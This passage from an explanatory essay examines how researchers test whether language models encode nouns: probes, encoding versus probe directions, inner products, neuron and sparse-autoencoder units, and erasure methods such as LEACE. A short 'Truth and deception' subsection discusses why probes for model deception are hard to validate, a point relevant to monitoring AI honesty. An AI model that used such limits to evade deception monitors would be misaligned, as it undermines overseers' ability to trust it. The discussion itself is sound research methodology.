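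Tony Plate objected that averaging might produce such a tree without any learning. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding word, and words of the same class follow similar words, so their average hidden states would resemble one another anyway. Elman responded by clustering all roughly 27,000 individual states. The same tree appeared, and no occurrence of a word fell into another word's branch. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would have answered the objection more directly.

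Elman also replaced *man* with a new word, *zog*, and ran the trained network on new sentences without further training. *Zog* took the same place in the tree as *man* had. The network had not been trained on *zog*, so the surrounding words alone must have made the hidden states for *zog* noun-like.

Elman's sentences made the distinction unusually easy to find. Every sentence began with a noun followed by a verb, and any third word was a noun. Natural language is less regular, but *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input* (2024) found a similar distinction in models trained on small collections that included the language one child heard. The models had to decide whether a noun or a verb belonged in a gap, as in *we are going to … here*. Every model was right more than 90% of the time, while nouns were the answer for 35% to 70% of the gaps, depending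 on the dataset.

Experiments with invented words also work in larger models. Kim and Smolensky devised a test in which BERT receives two new tokens with random vectors. One appears in a noun's position (*I saw a wug run*) and the other in, say, an adjective's. Training changes only these two vectors, and the experimenter then checks whether BERT gives each token the higher probability in new sentences that call for its part of speech. Misra and Kim (2023) found in *Abstraction via exemplars?* that a token trained as a noun moved towards the vectors of familiar nouns.

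They then created vectors for new tokens without training. They reduced the vectors of familiar words to two dimensions, picked random points from the regions occupied by nouns and verbs, and converted those points into vectors for the new tokens. BERT put these tokens in the right kind of position 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 80% for nouns and adjectives. The new tokens had no spelling, history or meaning of their own, which excludes most of the cues in the table. The regions might still reflect concreteness, since familiar nouns name visible things more often than familiar verbs do.

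### When distribution is a confound

Linguists usually define English nouns by their grammatical behaviour. If they are right, a direction that tracks the whole pattern of positions in which nouns occur tracks nounhood, not "only distribution". A direction that tracks just one part of the pattern is still inadequate. For example, one that responds only to a preceding *the* will miss the noun *goats* in *goats eat*.

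If nouns are words for people, places and things, the same evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Distribution is then only a correlate, which the probe should ignore. For example, *pacing* in *his pacing to and fro* appears where a noun can, but it names an action. Few linguists accept this definition, but Manning suspects that annotators often rely on it because they learnt it at school. The labels may therefore mix two concepts, and a probe that fits them well need not track either exactly.

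A third view is that nouns belong to an abstract category in the grammar, and that this category causes their distribution. Distributional cues are then evidence that a word is a noun rather than what makes it one. To show that a model represents the category as well as the cues, an experimenter would need words that the grammar treats as nouns but that behave unusually for nouns. Finding them requires a theory of the grammar, so the result would depend on whether that theory is correct.

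Some linguists, including William Croft and Martin Haspelmath, doubt that "noun" names the same category in every language, because the constructions that identify word classes vary between languages. In Nuu-chah-nulth, a language of Vancouver Island, the word for "man" can be the predicate of a sentence, and the word for "work" can take the ending that corresponds to *the*. Linguists disagree about whether such languages distinguish nouns from verbs the way English does. If the sceptics are right, a noun direction found in English may fail on another language and still track English nouns.

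Rarity, capital letters and concreteness are confounds under both the distributional and grammatical definitions of a noun. A position or a plural ending is a confound only if the researcher's definition excludes it.

### Testing on other datasets and languages

A direction can also seem to track a property because the test texts are too much alike. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) computed vectors for 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences furthest along a given direction. For one coordinate of BERT's last layer, the top sentences from a set of online questions were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated historical events, and those from a set of novels described characters handling objects.

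Annotators who did not know how the researchers had chosen each set of ten sentences agreed on a pattern for 80% of the single coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. Each coordinate showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, mainly because the collections occupied different regions of the space and nearby sentences tend to have similar content. The sentences furthest along any direction in one collection are therefore likely to resemble one another.

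Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues tracked how often common words appeared along each coordinate. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 23–30% of word-coordinate pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The same held in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than expected by chance.

A noun probe is less prone to this illusion, because the experimenter chooses the property in advance and measures it on all the test words instead of ten extreme ones. The probe can still find a direction that separates nouns from other words only within one kind of text, such as financial newspapers, where many nouns are company names and sums of money.

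Results from other languages need similar care. Goliakova and Langlois, in *What do BERT word embeddings learn about the French language?*, tested whether ten models' vectors distinguish French nouns from adjectives and verbs. They gave each model words in isolation and assigned each word to the class whose median vector was closer. Accuracy ranged from 54% to 90%.

In the multilingual models, nouns made up 57–66% of the words tested, so always answering "noun" would have scored higher than all five. This does not show that a linear probe would fail, because a comparison with medians is a different and weaker method. The models were also tested on different words, with between 3,401 and 15,579 nouns each, because the test left out any word that a model splits into pieces. Some of the variation between models may therefore come from their vocabularies.

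Li and Kim tested whether grammaticality probes transfer between languages by training them on English sentences and testing them on French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Mandarin. They used a lenient standard, counting a probe as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 points. In the Llama models, the English-trained probes succeeded almost as often as probes trained on the test language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell sharply. A similar test for nouns would be especially useful with a language such as Mandarin, which has no articles and no endings like *-tion*, because those cues could not explain a successful transfer.

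### Truth and deception

Nouns are easy to test this way. Annotators agree on most words, large labelled corpora exist, and some words can be used both as nouns and as other parts of speech. An experimenter can also invent a word and decide whether it is a noun by choosing its position in a sentence.

Probes for truth lack several of these advantages. Simple statements such as *Paris is in France* have uncontroversial labels, but *Paris is in Spain* is less familiar and less plausible as well as false, so a probe could separate the two without tracking truth. Testing a truth probe on surprising truths and popular misconceptions would be the equivalent of testing a noun probe on abstract nouns and concrete verbs. Even then, a direction might track what people usually believe or would accept as sensible. The paper on falsehood and impossibility mentioned earlier treats them as separate directions,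 so a probe trained on absurd falsehoods may not detect ordinary ones.

Li and Kim's experiments give some idea of how such properties overlap. They tested grammaticality probes on 26 datasets for other properties, 11 of which contrasted true and false statements. The probes succeeded in 11.2% of these tests, compared with 55.9% when the training and test datasets both concerned grammaticality. Probes trained on the other properties succeeded in 11.5% of the grammaticality tests. The overlap was concentrated in a few datasets, so a researcher who tried only one or two could have found either complete independence or a shared direction. A truth probe needs to be tested in the same way, by training it on one subject, such as geography, and testing it on many others.

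Labels are a bigger problem for questions whose answers people dispute or do not know, which is where truth probes would be most useful. A probe trained on easy questions may also work on these, but the experimenter has no labels to check it against.

Deception is harder still, because whether a statement is true doesn't show whether it was meant to mislead. To label a model's statement as deceptive, an experimenter has to know what the model took to be true when it produced the statement. The experimenter can instruct the model to lie and use the instruction as the label, but a probe could then succeed by detecting the instruction. Checking for this would require cases where the model deceives without being told to, and identifying those cases requires the knowledge that the probe was supposed to provide. A noun probe avoids this problem because people can decide whether *goat* is a noun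 without knowing anything about the model.

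## Which direction is the noun direction

Even a noun probe that passes all these tests does not identify a unique noun direction. Several sets of weights may separate the same words, and none of them need match the direction in which a vector moves when a word changes from a verb to a noun and all else stays fixed. This is called the encoding direction, while the probe direction is the one along which nounhood is easiest to read.

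### Six words in two dimensions

Suppose a model gives each word the vector (n + f, f), where n is 1 for nouns and −1 for other words, and f is −2 for rare words, 0 for moderately common ones and 2 for very common ones.

| Word | n | f | Vector | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *axolotl* | 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| *goat* | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| *time* | 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 |
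| *abscond* | −1 | −2 | (−3, −2) | −1 |
| *eat* | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| *of* | −1 | 2 | (1, 2) | −1 |

The average noun vector is (1, 0) and the average vector for other words is (−1, 0), so the two averages differ along (1, 0). This is also the encoding direction, because replacing a verb with an equally common noun raises n by 2 and adds (2, 0) to the vector.

However, a word's position along (1, 0) does not reliably indicate its class. A threshold at zero on the first coordinate sorts only four of the six words correctly, putting *axolotl* among the other words and *of* among the nouns, and no other threshold does better. These errors occur because frequency also affects the first coordinate. The second coordinate contains only frequency, so subtracting it from the first leaves n. A probe with weights (1, −1) therefore sorts all six words correctly.

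The direction that works best for reading nounhood works poorly for changing it, because moving a vector along that direction also changes f. Adding (1, −1) raises n by 2 but lowers f by 1, which moves *eat* to (0, −1), the position of a noun somewhat rarer than *goat*. Adding (2, 0) instead moves *eat* exactly to *goat*.

The six words do not determine the probe direction either. Weights of (1, −a) give a word the score n + (1 − a)f, which separates the classes for any a between 0.5 and 1.5. Only a = 1 removes frequency from the score. With a = 1.4, the probe would misclassify a noun with an f of 3.

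The class averages can be misleading too. They differ along the encoding direction only because the nouns and the other words are equally common in this example. If we remove *time* and *abscond*, the nouns are rarer than the other words, as they are in English, and the averages become (0, −1) and (0, 1). The difference between them is then at right angles to the encoding direction, even though replacing a verb with an equally common noun would still add (2, 0).

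### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a case with the same form as the six-word example. One channel records a brain signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), but the nonzero second weight doesn't show that the second channel contains the brain signal.

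Haufe and colleagues call a classifier's weights a filter, and they call the strength of a signal in each channel the signal's activation pattern. A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel everything else, so its weights depend on the noise as well as the signal. In another of their examples, two conditions differ on average only in the first channel. The first channel's correlation with the condition is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04, yet the best linear classifier, which reaches 0.92, gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

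Whether a filter is enough depends on the purpose. It is enough for a brain-computer interface, which only has to read the signal accurately. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the signal is, and could cut the wrong tissue by reading the filter as a map.

A formula converts a filter into a pattern. If w is the weight vector, s the resulting score and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, the pattern is

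a = Σw / Var(s)

For the six words, Σ has the rows (11/3, 8/3) and (8/3, 8/3). Multiplying Σ by the probe direction (1, −1) gives (1, 0). The scores have a variance of 1, so the formula's result is also (1, 0), which is the encoding direction.

The formula cannot separate nounhood from properties that correlate with it in the data. When *time* and *abscond* are removed, the formula turns the same probe into (0, −1), because words with high noun scores are now also rarer. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern is only as good as the assumptions behind the classifier. To recover an encoding direction for nouns, an experimenter would need nouns and other words matched for frequency, concreteness and any other property that affects the vectors.

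### When the two directions are almost at right angles

In the six-word example, the probe and encoding directions are 45 degrees apart. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the angle can be almost 90 degrees. They write a model's vector as a sum of features,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where zᵢ is the strength of a feature and aᵢ is its representation vector, which corresponds to an encoding direction. A probe vector bᵢ recovers zᵢ exactly if its dot product with aᵢ is 1 and its dot product with every other representation vector is 0. It does not have to be parallel to aᵢ. For the six words, the probe (1, −1) works because it is at right angles to (1, 1), the direction along which frequency moves the vectors.

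Their construction starts with a unit vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra unit vectors, p and q, all nearly at right angles to one another. It then sets

aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq

The parts containing p and q contribute almost nothing to the dot product of a probe vector and a representation vector, so the product is close to 1 when both vectors are for the same feature and close to 0 when they are for different features. The errors are small, and if only a few features are active at once, their sum is also small. But the cosine of the angle between aᵢ and bᵢ is about 1/(1 + λ²), which is 0.1 when λ = 3, an angle of 84 degrees.

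In this construction, any two representation vectors also have a cosine of about 0.9. Someone comparing these vectors by angle might conclude that nounhood and past tense are nearly the same feature, although the probes distinguish the two features almost perfectly.

The construction needs long vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Since the dot product of aᵢ and bᵢ has to be close to 1, the cosine can be small only if the product of the lengths is large. With λ = 3, each vector has a length of about 3.2. Garg and colleagues show that if no vector is longer than γ and the probe's error is below ε, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, the probe and representation vectors coincide, and different features are at right angles.

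A long probe vector is also sensitive to noise, because independent noise in each coordinate shifts the score in proportion to the vector's length. This is some reason to doubt that real models come close to the extreme case, but it doesn't determine the angle for nouns in any particular model.

### Angles and inner products

The angle between two directions depends on the inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. The dot product is one such rule. Others multiply one of the vectors by a suitable matrix before taking the dot product, so two directions can be at right angles under one inner product but not under another.

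Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that a model's training does not determine which rule to use for measuring angles between vectors. In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of a context vector, which summarises the text so far, with an output vector for each possible next word. The higher the product, the more probable the word. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all the dot products and predictions the same but can change the angles between output vectors.

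Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product based on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language do in *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. A causal inner product puts the directions of such concepts at right angles. On the assumption that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at the rule

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

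where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The assumption allows a whole family of inner products. Park and colleagues use this one for convenience and say they have no principle for selecting a unique member.

If the six word vectors are output vectors, Σ⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 11/8). The noun direction (1, 0) and the frequency direction (1, 1) are at right angles under the inner product defined by Σ⁻¹, because their inner product is 0. Multiplying (1, 0) by Σ⁻¹ gives the probe direction, (1, −1). This reverses the formula for patterns, which multiplies the probe direction by Σ.

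Park and colleagues tested the theory on 27 concepts in a version of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights. For 26 of them, differences between paired words such as *king* and *queen* lined up with a common direction much more closely than differences between randomly paired words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the common direction for gender, multiplied by Σ⁻¹, to the context vector for *Long live the* made *queen* more probable relative to *king* but left the relative probability of *king* and *King* almost unchanged. With a large enough addition, *queen* became the most probable next word and *king* fell out of the top five.

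Three of the concepts turned verbs into nouns by adding *-er*, *-tion* or *-ment*. These are close to the concept of being a noun, but each also involves a particular ending and kind of meaning. No word differs from *goat* only in not being a noun. *Walk* can be a noun or a verb, but both uses share one output vector. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), acknowledges that word pairs cannot define many natural concepts, such as being an animal.

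### Random directions are nearly orthogonal too

Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this result provides little information about the model. Using Σ⁻¹ amounts to "whitening" the vectors, or rescaling and rotating them until their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally spread out. If the space had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could put all the word vectors exactly at right angles, so any made-up categories would have the predicted geometry.

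Real vocabularies are larger than that, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are still nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. The experimenters repeated the follow-up's analysis of the language model Gemma-2B with nonsense categories, one of which contained *toaster*, *penguin* and *submarine*, and found the same near-right angles. They also found them between joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and when they replaced the trained output vectors with random ones.

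A right angle between a noun direction and a frequency direction would therefore be weak evidence that the model represents the two separately. Larger cosines also need checking, because they can arise when two differences share a word. Park and colleagues found that related concepts, such as ten involving verbs, were not orthogonal to one another. But the differences *eats* − *eat* and *eating* − *eat* both subtract the vector for *eat*. Even if the three word vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5.

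The criticism does not affect the finding that matched word pairs line up better than random ones, or the change from *king* to *queen*. But Lee and colleagues point out that the theory behind these results covers only the last layer. Many noun tests use hidden states from earlier layers.

### Which transformations a claim allows

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise the problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions, is not a definite claim until a researcher specifies which changes of coordinates count as redescribing the same vectors. Mathematicians call such a set of changes a group.

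For the six words, subtracting the second coordinate from the first turns (n + f, f) into (n, f). The encoding direction is still (1, 0). The probe needs new weights to give each word the same score as before, and those weights are also (1, 0), so the 45-degree angle between the two directions disappears.

The two directions behave differently because they are different kinds of object. If every word vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A, the difference between two words is also multiplied by A, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by the inverse of A's transpose to keep the probe's outputs the same. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can convert probes into differences consistently under every invertible A. An inner product provides a rule, but it is consistent only under transformations that preserve lengths, or under those that preserve angles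 if only the direction matters.

| Transformations allowed | What they preserve | A noun claim that remains meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| All invertible linear maps and shifts | Straight lines and the dimensions of subspaces | A hyperplane separates nouns from other words |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | Angles as well | The noun and frequency directions are at right angles |
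| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths and distances as well | The average noun is 2 units from the average verb |

Allowing fewer transformations makes more claims meaningful, but the model's design limits which transformations we can exclude. For example, a transformer computes attention from dot products of "query" and "key" vectors. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves those dot products, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. But it can change the angle between two directions in the query vectors, so that angle is not a fact about what the model computes.

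The probe that training finds can also depend on the coordinates. If training penalizes large weights, stretching one coordinate changes the best probe, even though the stretched vectors contain the same information. Most noun tests avoid this problem if they report only that nouns are linearly separable or linearly available. A researcher who compares angles between noun directions or moves vectors by a fixed distance needs to justify the choice of coordinates.

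### One direction or several

A linear probe with two classes has a single direction, but nounhood may occupy more than one. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) looked for the smallest subspace that preserves part-of-speech information. They projected vectors from ELMo and BERT onto *d* dimensions, trained a probe with one hidden layer on the projections, and took the smallest *d* for which accuracy was within 5 points of the best they could achieve. The table shows the results for the 45 Penn Treebank tags and for a control task in BERT.

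| BERT layer | Real tags, accuracy | Real tags, dimensions | Control, accuracy | Control, dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 81% | 4 | 77% | 26 |
| 1 | 84% | 5 | 80% | 128 |
| 4 | 88% | 6 | 80% | 128 |
| 8 | 88% | 7 | 75% | 256 |
| 12 | 85% | 10 | 68% | 256 |

The real tags needed between 4 and 10 dimensions out of 768. The averages of 45 classes can differ in as many as 44 independent directions, so the tags' directions overlap heavily. In ELMo, 5 or 6 dimensions were enough for 92–93% accuracy. The probes could use curved boundaries, but linear probes restricted to the same number of dimensions came within a point of these scores. In an untrained BERT, accuracy was much lower, and the tags at layer 1 needed 14 dimensions instead of 5.

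Hernandez and Andreas then checked whether these subspaces were nested. They kept the four noun tags, merged all the others into one "not applicable" class, and looked for a smaller noun subspace inside the part-of-speech subspace. Next, they looked inside the noun subspace for one that distinguished singular from plural proper nouns. Many layers had this hierarchy, and the noun and verb subspaces had about half as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace. They found no smaller noun subspace in BERT's static embeddings or in layers 1 and 4.

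An experiment tested whether BERT used these subspaces by removing them from its last layer. The smallest subspace for the noun task in that layer, called nounspace, had 4 dimensions, and the corresponding verbspace had 3. The removal set each vector's components in the subspace to zero and left the rest unchanged. BERT then had to fill in the missing subject or main verb in sentences such as *The author that the senators hurt is okay*. A distracting noun of the opposite grammatical number, here *senators*, always came between the subject and the main verb.

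Removing nounspace weakened BERT's preference for *author* over *authors* but had little effect on its choice between *is* and *are*. Removing verbspace affected the choice between *is* and *are* but had little effect on the choice between *author* and *authors*. Each removal took out less than 1% of the dimensions at a single position. This is good evidence that BERT's output step uses these subspaces for agreement, although it does not show whether earlier layers use them too.

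Nounspace helped BERT choose between kinds of noun, but BERT barely needed it to predict a noun at all. Removing nounspace lowered the total probability that BERT gave to nouns in the subject position from 85% to 82%. Yet a probe trained on nounspace could distinguish nouns from other words, because "not applicable" was one of its five classes. The same information must therefore have been available to BERT outside nounspace.

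An alternative method removes more by training a linear probe, deleting the directions the probe used, and repeating until no linear probe can beat the majority baseline. After Hernandez and Andreas used it to remove noun information, the probability of a noun in the subject position fell from 85% to 74%. Removing verb information the same way lowered the probability of a verb in the verb position from 54% to 38%. The larger effects suggest that BERT used several directions to choose the word class, but repeated deletion also removes more of the other information in the vector.

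The relevant directions could overlap because the features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists showing which of 10,000 words appeared in Wikipedia passages. Words that often appeared together received similar vectors, because the presence of *December* helps the network reconstruct *Christmas*. With only 200 dimensions, the vectors formed clusters such as verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights.

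If a language model arranges its features in a similar way, a noun direction could be the part shared by many narrower directions, such as those for animals, places and plural endings. A probe would find that shared part whether or not the model had a separate feature for nouns. A single line is also not enough for some properties, such as the days of the week, which need a circle.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

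Another way to look for a noun direction is to start with the transformer's neurons, the hidden units of its feedforward networks. In the simplest design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the result, back to the hidden state. The weights a neuron reads with and the vector it writes can point in different directions. Because the nonlinear function applies to each neuron separately, replacing the neurons with linear combinations of them would generally change what the model computes. This distinguishes neurons from arbitrary directions in the hidden state.

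Hernandez and Andreas tested whether a few coordinates of the vectors carry part of speech. They trained a probe on a ten-dimensional projection, then repeatedly zeroed the coordinate that mattered least. In BERT, they could remove about a third of the 768 coordinates without a significant loss of accuracy. The smallest sets that kept the accuracy had more than half of the coordinates, whereas 4 to 10 dimensions were enough when the directions could point anywhere. Because the search removed one coordinate at a time, smaller sets may exist. The result is about coordinates of the hidden state, not feedforward neurons.

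For years, many researchers thought it was a mistake to look for features in individual neurons. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. So researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, hoping that each unit in their output would correspond to one feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a unit for words beginning with *w* in the small language model Pythia-70M.

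Sparse autoencoder units have the same ambiguity as probes. A sparse autoencoder uses one set of weights to compute a unit's activity and another to rebuild the original vector, and researchers have disagreed about which set gives the feature's true direction. Garg and colleagues reply that a feature has both a probe vector and a representation vector, so neither has to be the only true direction. Sparse autoencoders also depend on the choice of coordinates, because training minimises the ordinary distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one.

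Bondielli and colleagues' noun probes leave open whether any single unit picks out nouns, because they used labels to combine many units.

Two lines of work from late 2026 have revived the case for neurons. In an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main function.

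A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. In one test on a Qwen model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of the network chosen for each token raised the prediction error by 2.9%. The blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed to stay within the same increase in error. That share fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction may still involve a great many neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

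*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word *John* more probable, although the inputs look unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

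A search for noun neurons should therefore test both what activates a neuron and what the neuron writes. A neuron that detects nouns could write something else, such as a prediction that a verb will follow. Another could predict nouns, becoming active after *the* and making nouns more probable as the next word. A researcher looking only at their activity could easily confuse the two.

### What a noun unit found without labels would add

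A probe finds a noun direction because someone trained it on noun labels. A neuron's weights are fixed before anyone labels a word, and a sparse autoencoder learns its units without grammatical labels. If a neuron or autoencoder unit were active on nearly all nouns and few other words, the experimenter's labels could not have created the match.

The labels would still help to select the unit, but a chance match would be much less likely than with a trained probe. Bondielli and colleagues' experiment had 130,246 units. Choosing one and deciding whether its activity means "noun" or "not a noun" gives at most 260,492 ways to divide a list of words. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to divide 40 words into two classes, so the chance that some unit matches random labels perfectly is less than one in four million. A linear probe on BERT's 768 coordinates, however, can fit any labels for 40 words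 in general position. The description length of a unit is about 17 bits, compared with many thousands for a full set of probe weights.

Such a unit would support the third premise, that the separation comes from the learned vectors. If the unit comes from a sparse autoencoder, a comparison with an untrained model would still be necessary, because the autoencoder is itself trained. The fourth premise would need the same tests as before, since a unit, like a probe, can track concreteness or a preceding *the*.

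An unlabelled unit may also be less accurate than a trained probe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text by examining what activated them and what they output. The neurons generally did better than searches based on keywords or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors were about as effective as trained methods at changing a model's behaviour. A noun neuron could similarly label words less accurately than a probe and still be a good way to change how a model treats them.

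Failing to find a noun unit would be weak evidence that the model does not represent nounhood, because many units could each encode part of it. Finding a noun neuron would support the fifth premise more than finding a noun unit in a sparse autoencoder, because the neuron is part of the model's own computation. The neuron could still have a negligible effect on the output, and measuring that effect requires changing the neuron's activity.

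## Whether the model uses the noun direction

A probe can read a property from a network's vectors even if the property did not help with the task the network learnt. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They froze each network and trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences. The best probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For networks trained on the same number of unrestricted pairs, the best figure was 82.9%.

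Much of this information came from the GloVe embeddings the networks started with, which had been trained on other text. When the networks started from random embeddings, probes for tense and for singular and plural reached only 61–71% after restricted training. That was still above chance, and unrestricted training again gave about the same results. In a further experiment with artificial strings, a random half contained the letter *c*, which was irrelevant to the task. Probes could still detect it in the networks' vectors well above chance, though less easily in smaller networks.

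The probes had a hidden layer, so these results do not show that the information was linearly available. The restriction was also imperfect, because the automatic tense labels matched the probing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. Still, the near-identical scores make it hard to infer from a probe's accuracy that a network uses the information the probe detects. Noun information is more useful to a language model than tense was to these networks, because information that a noun comes next helps predict the next word. But an experimenter has to change the vectors to find out whether the model uses it.

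### Removal tests and their controls

A removal test is a simple version of Harding's test for use. The experimenter erases a property from a model's vectors and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced two controls for such tests.

The first control deletes the same number of random directions, because almost any change to the vectors can worsen a model's performance. If this worsens performance as much as removing the property does, the test gives no evidence that the property mattered.

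The second control checks whether the removal also took out other information. The experimenter attaches the true label to each altered vector, as 32 extra numbers, and retrains the model's output step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal may still have deleted other information, since a retrained output step can use the label to compensate for its loss.

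### Three ways to remove nounhood from six words

The six-word example shows how removal methods differ. Each word has the vector (n + f, f), where n is 1 for nouns and −1 for other words, and f is the word's frequency.

Iterative nullspace projection is the method of repeated deletion that Hernandez and Andreas used on BERT. Deleting a probe's direction w from a vector x gives

x − (w·x / w·w) w

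The first probe finds the direction (1, −1). Deleting it turns (n + f, f) into (f + n/2, f + n/2), so *goat* moves to (0.5, 0.5) and *eat* to (−0.5, −0.5). The nouns still have a higher average than the other words, so nounhood is still linearly available, and a second probe classifies four of the six words correctly. All six vectors now lie on one line, so deleting the second probe's direction moves every word to (0, 0) and removes frequency along with nounhood.

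Mean projection deletes the direction between the two class averages, here (1, 0), in a single step, which leaves (0, f). The class averages are now equal, so by the class-means theorem no linear predictor can recover nounhood. Frequency remains in the second coordinate. The method still changes more than it has to, since it moves *time* from (3, 2) to (0, 2) although being a noun contributed only 1 of the 3 in its first coordinate.

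LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", removes all linearly available information about a property with the smallest possible average squared change to the vectors. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, W whitens the vectors, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P projects onto the whitened directions along which the vectors vary with the labels. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula becomes

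r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the class averages. The part in brackets measures how noun-like a word is, using the probe direction Σ⁻¹δ. LEACE then subtracts that amount along δ. For the six words, it reads n with (1, −1) and subtracts (n, 0), which leaves (f, f).

| Method | *goat*, originally (1, 0) | *time*, originally (3, 2) | *of*, originally (1, 2) | Average squared change |
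|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, one round | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 6.3 |
| Mean projection | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 3.7 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 1 |

LEACE works this cleanly only because nouns and other words are equally common in the example. Without *time* and *abscond*, the nouns are rarer, and LEACE leaves (n + f, n + f). *Goat* and *of* then have the same vector, (1, 1), although *of* is far more common. A model that used only frequency, and not nounhood, would therefore make worse predictions from these vectors.

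Both controls could miss this mistake. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, deleting one random direction would do little harm. If the experimenter gave n back, a retrained output step could subtract it from n + f and recover the frequency exactly. A removal test may therefore show only that the model uses something correlated with being a noun, so it cannot replace the comparisons needed for the fourth premise.

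In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a similar case. If people used *walk* only in the plural and *go* only in the singular, the choice of verb would reveal its number, so removing all information about number would require removing the verb's identity too. They break such correlations by combining the number component of one vector with the remaining components of another. They then measure information from the model's own predictions instead of a probe's. By this measure, deleting the single direction that LEACE finds for verb number removed 78% of the information about number in GPT-2 and 76% in Llama 2. They could not tell whether the rest survived because of correlated features or because the models also encode number nonlinearly.

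### Removing word classes from BERT

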